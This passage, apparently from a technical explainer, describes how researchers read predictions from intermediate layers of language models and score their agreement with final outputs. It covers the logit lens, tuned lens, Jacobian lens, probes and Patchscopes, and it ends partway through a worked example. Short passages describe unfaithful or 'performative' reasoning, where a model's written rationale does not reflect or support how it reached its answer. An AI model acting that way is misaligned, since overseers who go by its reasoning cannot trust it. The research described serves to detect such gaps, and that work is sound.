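# Measuring consistency between intermediate-layer representations and final outputs of language models

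## What is being compared when layers are checked against the output?

A large language model is a neural network that writes answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It computes each prediction through a stack of layers, and anyone with access to the model's internals can record the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Researchers have several methods for turning those numbers into a prediction, as though the computation had stopped at that layer. They can then check whether this early prediction matches the answer that the full stack gives. The work is part of interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the effort to learn how models work internally instead of only watching what they produce.

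### One token through the model

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position in a text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The model splits a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each layer then revises the vector at every position, and the result is that position's hidden state after that layer. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers.

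Every layer makes two additions to the hidden state. An attention module brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "is" can come to reflect both "capital" and "France". A feed-forward network, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms each position separately. With normalisation steps left out, Barez and colleagues write the update as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

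where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. Because each layer adds to the vector and never replaces it outright, the last hidden state equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have contributed along the way. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In the notation of Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, the result is

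$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

with $W_U$ for the unembedding and LN for the rescaling, known as layer normalisation. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and 2, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Real vocabularies run to around 100,000 tokens. The model picks one token from this distribution, say "Paris", appends it to the text and starts again. Only the hidden state at the last position decides the next token, since that is the only position with access to the whole prompt.

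The hidden state has the same length after layer 5 as after layer 32, so the unembedding can be applied early. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) treats the residual stream as a path where each point maps to a distribution over tokens. A readout is any method that turns a hidden state into a prediction, and the token or answer it assigns to an intermediate layer is that layer's latent prediction. For example, the logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate state, while a probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from hidden states.

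### Three things called "the output"

"The output" in this comparison may mean the final-layer distribution, the token the model emits, or the answer a reader takes from the finished text.

Depending on the decoding rule, the emitted token may not be the most probable one in the model's output distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random from the distribution, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely one. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark that tests moral reasoning with fables, scored multiple-choice answers both from the first generated token and from the probabilities of the option labels, and noted that the choice of method matters only at temperatures above 0. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, but Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models in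 the comparison offered nothing equivalent, which leaves outside evaluators of those models with little beyond the text.

The gap between the first token's distribution and the completed answer is wider, and it persists under greedy decoding. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to six chat models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families. They recorded the most probable option letter at the first token, then let the model write its reply and used a classifier to identify the option it chose. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model scored 41.0% when graded on its text and 34.9% when graded on its first-token probabilities. Its mismatch rate reached 66.2% on survey questions about public issues. The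 mismatches arise partly from refusals and from replies that open with a pleasantry such as "Sure" before giving a letter.

These are old models, and larger ones in the same study did better, but the underlying problem remains. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), forced models to begin their solutions with tokens they would rarely choose. The instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B-it gives its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, its correctness was nearly the same whichever of the twenty it began with. In the base version, which had no instruction tuning, correctness fell from 70.01% with the top-ranked opening to 55.30% with the twentieth. A chat model's near-certain first token may therefore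 reflect a habit of phrasing and have little bearing on whether the solution is right.

The three meanings matter when choosing the token position at which to compare layers with an output. In "Sure, the answer is B", hidden states at the first token relate to the word "Sure" rather than to the answer, B. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by converting all its datasets to true-or-false questions and reading the layers at the answer token, which contains the whole answer. A proof or a paragraph of advice has no such token, so scoring it requires a rule for combining many tokens.

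### Four kinds of consistency

"Consistency" has many meanings. Xie and colleagues use "internal consistency" for the share of intermediate layers whose latent prediction matches the final answer. This measure compares predictions within a single run of the model on a single prompt, so only depth varies.

Self-consistency compares several answers that the same model samples for the same prompt. In its best-known use, the model generates several solutions and the most frequent answer is selected. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the term is also used for deductive reasoning that never contradicts itself, and *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that it can mean giving similar explanations for similar inputs. The sampling sense is the direct alternative to layer-based scores, because both can serve as a confidence signal for an answer.

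A third body of work changes the wording of the question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used deterministic decoding to test 13 models on paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks for identical meaning. Paraphrasing changed the correctness label of up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. Average accuracy hides most of this variation. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, taking the majority result across paraphrases changed accuracy by only half a percentage point, although 30.8% of the paraphrase sets held more than one label. Because decoding was deterministic, repeated runs on any one wording would have agreed perfectly, so stability across samples doesn't guarantee stability across phrasings. Faghih and colleagues also describe a correct answer to at least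 one paraphrase as evidence of "latent" knowledge, which they infer entirely from outputs rather than hidden states.

This kind of agreement can be partial. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) scores free-text answers by their average similarity across all pairs, so a model that repeats the same false claim in every reply gets the highest score. Any agreement score, including one computed across layers, can likewise be high when the answers are wrong.

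Finally, a model may write out reasoning that does not support its answer. Xie and colleagues cite rationales that contradict the final prediction as a known failure, usually called unfaithful reasoning. A reader can sometimes catch such a contradiction from the text alone. However, the written reasoning and answer may also agree with each other while a readout of the layers' hidden states yields something else.

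Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, tried to unify this literature. They treat each kind of consistency as agreement within a set of samples, which can come from three places. Response consistency is agreement among complete texts, decoding consistency is agreement among the tokens that different decoding strategies select, and latent consistency is agreement among attention heads and hidden states. One simple measure is the negative variance of the set. For example, five replies of 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4 to a counting question score −0.24, while perfect agreement would score 0.

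Liang and colleagues illustrated the scheme by asking Llama3-8B-Instruct how many full stops a short string contained. Five sampled responses gave 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Five decoding strategies gave 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4. At the latent level, they kept one attention head active in a chosen layer, set the attention output of that layer's other heads to zero, and noted the most probable token at the end. Two heads in layer 0 both gave 0, two in layer 15 gave 5 and 4, and two in layer 30 both gave 4. They call the pattern an hourglass because disagreement is wide in the early layers, narrow at decoding, and wide again in the written responses. The example covers only one question, one model and six heads, so it illustrates the definitions but is hardly a finding about language models.

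The terms here are easy to confuse. Liang and colleagues use "internal consistency" as the umbrella term for all three levels, including agreement between finished texts. The experiment behind their "latent consistency" disables parts of the network and lets the altered model run to the end. That name also seems to describe what Xie and colleagues measure, but their method reads the successive layers of an intact model, so a model could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

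| What has to agree | What varies | Hidden states needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate layers and final answer ("internal consistency" in Xie and colleagues) | Depth within one run | Yes |
| Several sampled answers (self-consistency) | Random draws | No |
| Answers to paraphrases | Wording of the prompt | No |
| Written reasoning and answer | Part of the same response | No |
| Predictions with single heads active ("latent consistency" in Liang and colleagues) | Which head stays on | Access to internals, to switch heads off |

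### Measuring confidence and distance

Whichever kind of agreement they measure, researchers usually then test whether the score tracks correctness. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of right answers. For example, about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration by grouping answers into bins by score and averaging the gap between mean score and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. If one of two bins holds 60 answers with a mean score of 0.9 and 80% accuracy, and the other holds 40 answers with a mean score of 0.6 and 60% accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

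Xie and colleagues define calibration more loosely. They require only that a higher score go with a higher probability of being correct, so a score that was always half the true probability would qualify, though its ECE would be poor. The usual statistic for such a ranking property is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

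Other studies compare whole distributions, because matching top tokens is a coarse test. A layer that splits its probability 51 to 49 between "true" and "false" has the same latent prediction as one that splits it 99 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $Q$ lies from a distribution $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and its value depends on their order. If the final-layer distribution $P$ is (0.9, 0.1) and the intermediate-layer distribution $Q$ is (0.5, 0.5), then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is 0.53 bits and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$ is 0.74 bits. The divergence is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to an outcome that $P$ allows. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, by contrast, is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit. It is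 the mean of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|M)$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|M)$, where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. In this example it is 0.15 bits.

### Same answer, different route

A 32-layer model might answer "true" to two questions, each time with a probability of 0.9. On one question, a readout gives "true" at every layer from the twelfth onwards. On the other, it gives "false" up to the twenty-ninth layer and "true" only after that. The emitted token and the final-layer distribution are the same in both cases, but the intermediate layers differ. Researchers who measure internal consistency hope that the late reversal marks an answer that deserves less trust.

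Differences in timing occur in real models. Lombardo and colleagues trained readouts for eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and tracked when the model's final prediction first became the top-ranked token. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the share of positions where it already ranked first rose from 20% to 35%. These percentages come from general text and code, where many tokens are easy to guess, so they do not carry over to answers on a reasoning test. They also depend on the readout. In two of the 32-billion-parameter models, the plain logit lens recovered almost nothing until the last phase of layers, although the trained readout already ranked the model's final prediction first at about one position in five in the first layer.

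## How can an intermediate layer be read as a prediction?

A model applies its unembedding only to the last hidden state. To get a prediction from an earlier layer, a researcher has to add a readout, a step that the model does not perform. Several readouts are possible, and they can give different results for the same hidden state, as the two that Lombardo and colleagues compared did. The choice of readout also determines what it means for a layer to disagree with the output.

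### The logit lens

The simplest readout skips the remaining layers. A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020 with experiments on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the residual stream. If $F_k$ stands for everything that layer $k$ adds, the model's logits are

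$$W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

whichever layer $\ell$ one starts from. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

The token with the highest logit is the layer's latent prediction. The lens needs no training. At the last layer, it reproduces the model's output exactly because no later layers add to the representation.

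Xie and colleagues leave the normalisation out of their notation for simplicity, but it affects the prediction. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries (many newer models skip this), divides by a measure of their size, and multiplies each entry by a weight learned in training. Without it, a longer hidden state would make a layer appear more confident. Logits of 2 and 1 give the first of two tokens a probability of 0.73, while a state five times as long would give logits of 10 and 5 and a probability of 0.993, with no change in what the vector encodes. Normalising removes that effect, but the learned weights are suited to last-layer states and may emphasise the wrong entries in earlier ones.

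The lens worked well on GPT-2, where its predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final output. It did much worse on other models of the period. On a sample passage, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the word the model had just read rather than a plausible next word. An agreement score would count such a layer as disagreeing with the output, even though its top token is not a competing prediction. nostalgebraist passed the intermediate state through the model's last layer before applying the unembedding, but this only partly solved the problem for GPT-Neo.

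Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two features of the hidden states. The later layers' contributions may have a nonzero average, so dropping them can remove a constant that the model relies on. The directions that carry information also drift with depth, so the unembedding can decode a vector from an early layer incorrectly. A few entries with very large variance make this worse. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of later layers.

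### Readouts that favour one answer

Even where the lens produces sensible words, it can be biased towards some of them. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging a layer's distribution over many positions in a text collection and comparing the result with the average final-layer distribution. Differences on individual tokens can cancel in such an average, leaving the systematic preference. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. The same divergence was 0.0068 bits between the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, which have 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

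According to the theory of rational belief, a forecaster's probabilities should not move in a direction that an observer can predict, since the observer could then bet against the forecaster and win on average. If the lens at layer 10 always gives the word "the" too low a probability, anyone who knows this can predict that the probability will rise by the last layer. The sequence of latent predictions therefore can't be read as a rational forecaster's updates on new evidence, at least without correction.

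The same problem is more damaging when there are only two possible answers. Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2-7B on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles about invented creatures. The penultimate layer gave "True" a probability of over 90% regardless of the context. Taken at face value, the layer's prediction would match every final answer of "True" and no final answer of "False".

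Their correction works on each layer separately:

1. For every question $i$ in the dataset, they record the layer's probabilities for the two answers and rescale them to sum to one: $\hat p_i = p_i(\text{True}) / (p_i(\text{True}) + p_i(\text{False}))$.
2. They find the median of these values, $t$.
3. They assign the layer the prediction "True" if $\hat p_i \ge t$, and "False" otherwise.

For example, suppose a layer gives four questions values of 0.91, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.98. A threshold of 0.5 would label all four "True". Balancing uses the median, 0.945, as the threshold instead, so the first two become "False" and the last two stay "True". Each label then depends on whether the layer leans towards "True" more than it usually does.

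Balancing assumes that about half the answers should be "True", and Xie and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets to ensure this. Someone checking a single answer from a deployed model has no median to use and no guarantee of balance. The same hidden state could also count as "True" in one dataset and "False" in another. Rescaling also hides how little probability a layer may give either word. Probabilities of 0.0009 for "True" and 0.0001 for "False" become 0.9 and 0.1, although the layer gives 99.9% of its probability to other words. Because only two answers are possible after rescaling, a layer of pure noise will match the output about half the time.

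### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues instead correct the hidden state before it reaches the unembedding. Their tuned lens is

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

where $A_\ell$ is a square matrix and $b_\ell$ a vector, both specific to the layer. The matrix can rotate and stretch the state to undo the drift between layers, while the vector restores the missing constant. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to minimise

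$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens},\ell})\big]$$

which is the average divergence of the lens's distribution from the final-layer distribution. The matrix begins as the identity, so an untrained tuned lens equals the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65 million tokens in all. Where possible, the text came from held-out parts of the data used to train the model. A full set of lenses took under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

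The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, predicted text better across the models tested, and gave usable readings for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked about as well on chat data from Vicuna 13B, which was fine-tuned from LLaMA, as one fitted to Vicuna directly.

This training does not use correct answers. If the final layer gives a false statement a probability of 0.8, the lens learns to give it 0.8 as well. Belrose and colleagues see this as a safeguard, because training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model does not express. But training minimises the distance from the final output, which is also what a consistency score is supposed to measure, so a tuned lens raises agreement by construction. Where it still disagrees, probably no correction of this simple form can recover the final answer from that layer.

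Agreement is harder to interpret because $b_\ell$ is the same for every input. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In roughly the first third of the layers, the matrix was still effectively the identity, and the lens's entire advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$. A constant that favours common tokens will sometimes match the final output without using any information from the prompt. High agreement in early layers therefore means little unless it exceeds the agreement that such a constant achieves alone.

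### Intermediate steps and the Jacobian lens

A layer can also differ from the final answer because it holds a step on the way there. Gurnee and colleagues built a readout to find such steps, the Jacobian lens. It starts by asking how a small change to the hidden state after layer $\ell$ would alter the last hidden state, at the same position and at every later one. The matrix of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text to get one matrix per layer, $J_\ell$, and then compute

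$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens where $J_\ell$ is the identity. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no training target. It ranks words by how strongly the state would push the model, on average across contexts, towards producing them now or later.

To answer one test question, "red", the model first had to identify Mars. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it produced fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and placed "Mars" only further down its rankings. In another test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The Jacobian lens gave "arithmetic", then "nine", then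 "seven", none of which appeared in the text the model was writing. The logit lens also recovered "nine" and "seven" on mental arithmetic, but not the earlier labels.

Gurnee and colleagues picked their side-by-side examples to illustrate the other lenses' weaknesses, so their larger comparison is better evidence. They assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate word that was in neither the prompt nor the output, and they checked how highly each lens ranked that word at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and larger for tasks such as planning a rhyme. The tuned lens came last. But when they measured agreement with the model's next-token distribution, the tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst through most of the network.

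These tests suit a tool designed to find unspoken words, so they don't show that the Jacobian lens is the best readout for every purpose. They do show a problem with exact-match scores, which count "Mars" as a disagreement with "red" even though "Mars" is not a competing answer and may be a necessary step toward the right one. Xie and colleagues avoid this mismatch by considering only the two permitted answers, "True" and "False", but their method then assigns one of these answers even to a layer that represents an intermediate step.

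### Probes

A probe predicts a label of the researcher's choosing and does without the unembedding altogether. For a true-or-false label, the usual form is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{true} \mid h_\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_\ell + b)}}$$

The researcher collects hidden states from many questions, attaches a label to each, and adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions fit the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on questions left out of training. A probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has enough weights to fit a few hundred examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so high accuracy on the training questions doesn't show that the hidden states contain information about the labels.

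Xie and colleagues trained probes of this kind on Llama-2-7B's hidden states for PrOntoQA, with a separate probe for each layer at the end of each reasoning step. They used 80% of the questions for training and 20% for validation, with the correct answers as labels. In a different part of the study, they trained a probe on the last hidden state with the model's own answers as labels, and it predicted Llama-2-7B's PrOntoQA answers with 96.3% accuracy. They report that the fit was poorer with the correct answers as labels, since the model may not have the right answer.

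The distinction matters a great deal on this dataset because Llama-2-7B's accuracy was close to 50%. A probe that perfectly predicted the model's answers would therefore not help identify the correct ones, and the predictions of a perfect truth probe would differ from the model's answers on about half the questions.

Such contradictions may arise because the layer holds the correct answer in a form that later layers fail to use, or because the probe assembles an answer from information that the model never combines in that way. Suppose most false statements in a dataset contain "not". The hidden states almost certainly record whether "not" has appeared, so a probe could score well by detecting it. Its disagreements with the output would then reflect the dataset's wording. The Bau Lab, a research group that teaches interpretability methods, also warns that because a probe needs labels defined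 in advance, its results may not reflect how the model works on the task it was trained for.

### Patchscopes

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model itself to interpret a hidden state. The researcher runs the original prompt and saves the hidden state at one layer and position, then runs the model on a second prompt designed to reveal what the saved state encodes. This prompt can be a repetition pattern such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; x →". At the position of "x", the researcher replaces the model's hidden state with the saved one and lets the remaining layers run. If the saved state encodes "Paris", the model should continue the pattern with "Paris".

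Inserting an intermediate layer's state into a second prompt requires no training and can produce several words. However, the layers that run after the insertion may complete a calculation that the original layer had only begun, and the wording of the second prompt can also influence the output. A positive result therefore shows that the model can get from the state to the answer, but not that the original layer had already reached it.

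| Readout | What determines it | What disagreement with the output may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's own unembedding | The answer is absent, or present in a form the unembedding cannot read |
| Tuned lens | Training to match the final-layer distribution | A simple correction cannot recover the final answer from this layer |
| Jacobian lens | Average effect of the state on later outputs | The state promotes another word, possibly an intermediate step |
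| Truth probe | Training on labels from outside the model | The model fails to use what it encodes, or the probe relies on something else |
| Patchscopes | A second prompt and the layers that process it | The model cannot get from this state to the answer in the new context |

### Checking one readout against another

The choice of readout can reverse a finding. Belrose and colleagues asked whether the questions that Pythia 12B learned late in training were also the ones where its top prediction stopped changing at a later layer. On QQP, a test of whether two questions are duplicates, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the stronger positive correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

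More recent work has started to include cross-checks. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studies whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. At the end of each reasoning step, Li, Yang and colleagues use the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token, and treat a value above 0.3 as a sign that the model has committed to the answer. They then compare the lens with two other readouts.

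Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with the tuned lens on four combinations of model and benchmark, and the two gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least 99.2% of steps. This agreement doesn't establish their conclusion that the logit lens's assumption of linearity introduces no systematic bias, because the tuned lens is also linear apart from its added constant, and uses the same unembedding. The two lenses would agree perfectly on an answer stored in a form that neither can read. They also fitted the tuned lens on only 30 example questions, so if it started from the identity, as in the original recipe, it may have stayed close to the logit lens. Two readouts will also agree on most steps whenever one verdict is much more common than the other.

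Patchscopes is a more independent test, and the agreement was lower. Over 8,864 steps from three models, it matched the logit lens on 75.6% at mid-depth and 74.7% at the final layer. In nearly all the mismatches, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens did not, which happened on 24.4% of steps at mid-depth. Patchscopes therefore almost always confirms a commitment that the lens detects, which gives some support to the lens's positive readings. Its negative readings have much less support, because the lens may be missing an answer that is there.

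The final-layer figure needs a different explanation, because at that depth the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token distribution and so can't misread the next token. The two methods probably measure different things. At the end of a reasoning step, the next token usually starts another sentence, but the answer can still be recoverable from the hidden state.

For the same reason, Li and colleagues' claim that their alignment scores are lower bounds is doubtful. Their score is the share of steps at which the readout and the text agree on whether the answer has arrived. If the lens misses a commitment before the text states the answer, the step counts as agreement because neither source shows the answer yet, so detecting the commitment would lower the score.

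### Answers longer than one token

All the lenses work with single tokens. If the answer is "New Zealand", a readout just before it can give at most "New", which could also begin "New York". This is partly why Xie and colleagues chose datasets with one-token answers. The basic Jacobian lens has the same restriction, although Gurnee and colleagues describe an extension to phrases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may underestimate commitment to answers that span several tokens.

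One solution is to apply the lens at every position in the answer and multiply the probabilities:

$$p_\ell(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\ell(a_i \mid \text{prompt}, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

If a layer gives "New" a probability of 0.2 and then gives "Zealand" 0.9, the product is 0.18. But the 0.9 comes from a later position, where the model has already received "New" as input, so it gives little evidence of whether the hidden state at the first position encoded the whole name. The product also shrinks with each added token, and ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to only 0.35. Averaging the log probabilities corrects for length, but the later probabilities still depend on tokens the model has already received.

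A probe can treat the whole answer as one label if the researcher can list the possible answers in advance. Patchscopes can have the model generate the full answer, but this requires more computation after the layer in question.

### Decodable information and information in use

A successful readout shows that a hidden state contains enough information to yield a prediction, but not that later layers use that information. Xie and colleagues switched from probes to the logit lens because, they said, a probe's accuracy measures only how "extractable" the answer is. The lens uses the model's own unembedding, but at every layer except the last it also adds a step that the model doesn't perform. To find out what information the model uses, a researcher has to change the hidden state and check how the output changes.

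Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features of the hidden state as the model does. They searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output, replaced the state's component along each direction with its average value, and measured the change in the model's final distribution. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but had little effect on the model. This is good evidence that the lens uses features the model also uses, though Pythia 410M is tiny by current standards.

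Li and colleagues tested the logit lens by subtracting the answer token's direction $\hat d$ from the hidden state:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on ProsQA, a planning benchmark, the intervention switched answers between correct and incorrect in 11 of 20 cases (55%). For the same model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the rate never exceeded 10%. The method probably overstates the effect. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component exactly, but the researchers also tried 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever value changed the answer's probability most. At $\alpha = 10$, the component is reversed and nine times its original size. Some of the resulting text broke down into repeated word fragments, so part of the 55% may reflect general damage to the model.

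Swapping one concept for another is a more precise intervention. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the Jacobian lens gave "Soccer" just before the model named it. Replacing the "Soccer" component with an equal amount of "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". They also split the hidden-state patterns for many concepts into a part built from 16 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance, yet swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

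A model can also use information that a lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that called for a past-tense verb and asked it to predict the next word. The model chose the right tense, so it must have used information about tense, but "past" never appeared in the Jacobian lens. When they instead asked the model when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens while the model was reading the same passage.

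## How is agreement turned into a score?

A readout of a 32-layer model produces 31 latent predictions to compare with its final answer. To measure consistency, researchers have to reduce those comparisons to a single number. They can count the layers that match the final answer or measure distances between distributions. Both methods are reasonable, but they can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

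### Counting matching layers

Xie and colleagues use the simplest rule. They read every layer at the answer token and take the share whose latent prediction $\hat y^{\ell}$ equals the final answer $\hat y^{L}$:

$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathbb{1}\{\hat y^{\ell} = \hat y^{L}\}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out the final layer, which always matches itself. If 24 of the 31 intermediate layers match the final layer, internal consistency is 24/31, or about 0.77.

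The published scores don't quite fit this formula. For one PrOntoQA question, Xie and colleagues report scores of 0.875 and 0.656 for two of Mistral-7B's reasoning paths. These are 28/32 and 21/32, but Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so the formula can produce only multiples of 1/31. The code probably counts one extra state, either the final layer itself or the token's vector before the first layer. The difference is small with 32 layers, but it would prevent an exact replication.

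A weighted version lets some layers count more than others:

$$\mathrm{IC}_w = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\mathbb{1}\{\hat y^{\ell} = \hat y^{L}\}$$

Xie and colleagues learned the weights from 500 held-out questions per dataset. In another variant, they learned the weights on PrOntoQA alone and applied them to the other datasets. Both approaches require training, which is a disadvantage compared with the equal-weight version.

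Internal consistency scores can be used to weight votes. The model samples several reasoning paths, each path adds its score to the total for the answer it reached, and the answer with the largest total wins. Suppose three paths answer "True" with scores of 0.5 each, and two answer "False" with scores of 0.8 each. An ordinary majority vote gives "True", but the weighted vote gives "False" by 1.6 to 1.5.

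### Settling depth and the deep-thinking ratio

Counting matches ignores how strongly a layer favours its answer. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compare whole distributions instead. For each generated token $t$ and layer $\ell$, they use the logit lens to obtain a distribution $p_{t,\ell}$ and compute its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final-layer distribution:

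$$D_{t,\ell} = H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,\ell}}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p_{t,L}) - \tfrac12 H(p_{t,\ell})$$

Here $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$ is the Shannon entropy, which is larger when probability is spread more evenly. This expression is equivalent to the earlier definition of the divergence as an average of two Kullback–Leibler terms.

The token's settling depth is the first layer at which the smallest divergence so far is no greater than a threshold $g$:

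$$c_t = \min\Big\{\ell : \min_{j\le \ell} D_{t,j} \le g\Big\}$$

The deep-thinking ratio is then the share of the $T$ generated tokens that settle in the last layers, which begin at a fraction $\rho$ of the model's depth:

$$\mathrm{DTR} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{c_t \ge \lceil \rho L\rceil\}$$

The brackets $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ mean rounding up. Chen and colleagues set $g = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.85$. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 36 layers, a token therefore counts as "deep-thinking" if it settles in layers 31 to 36. If 150 of 1,000 tokens do so, the ratio is 0.15.

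A threshold of 0.5 bits is fairly permissive. If the final layer puts all its probability on one token, an earlier layer falls within the threshold once it gives that token a probability of about 0.3. Another token could hold the remaining 0.7, so a layer can count as settled even when its top prediction differs from the model's.

Late agreement also has opposite meanings in the two scores. Chen and colleagues treat it as a sign of computational effort and report that a higher ratio generally goes with higher accuracy, whereas under internal consistency it is a reason for doubt.

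### A worked example

Suppose a six-layer model answers two true-or-false questions, A and B, and a readout gives the following probabilities for "True". The divergences are in bits.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: P(True) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
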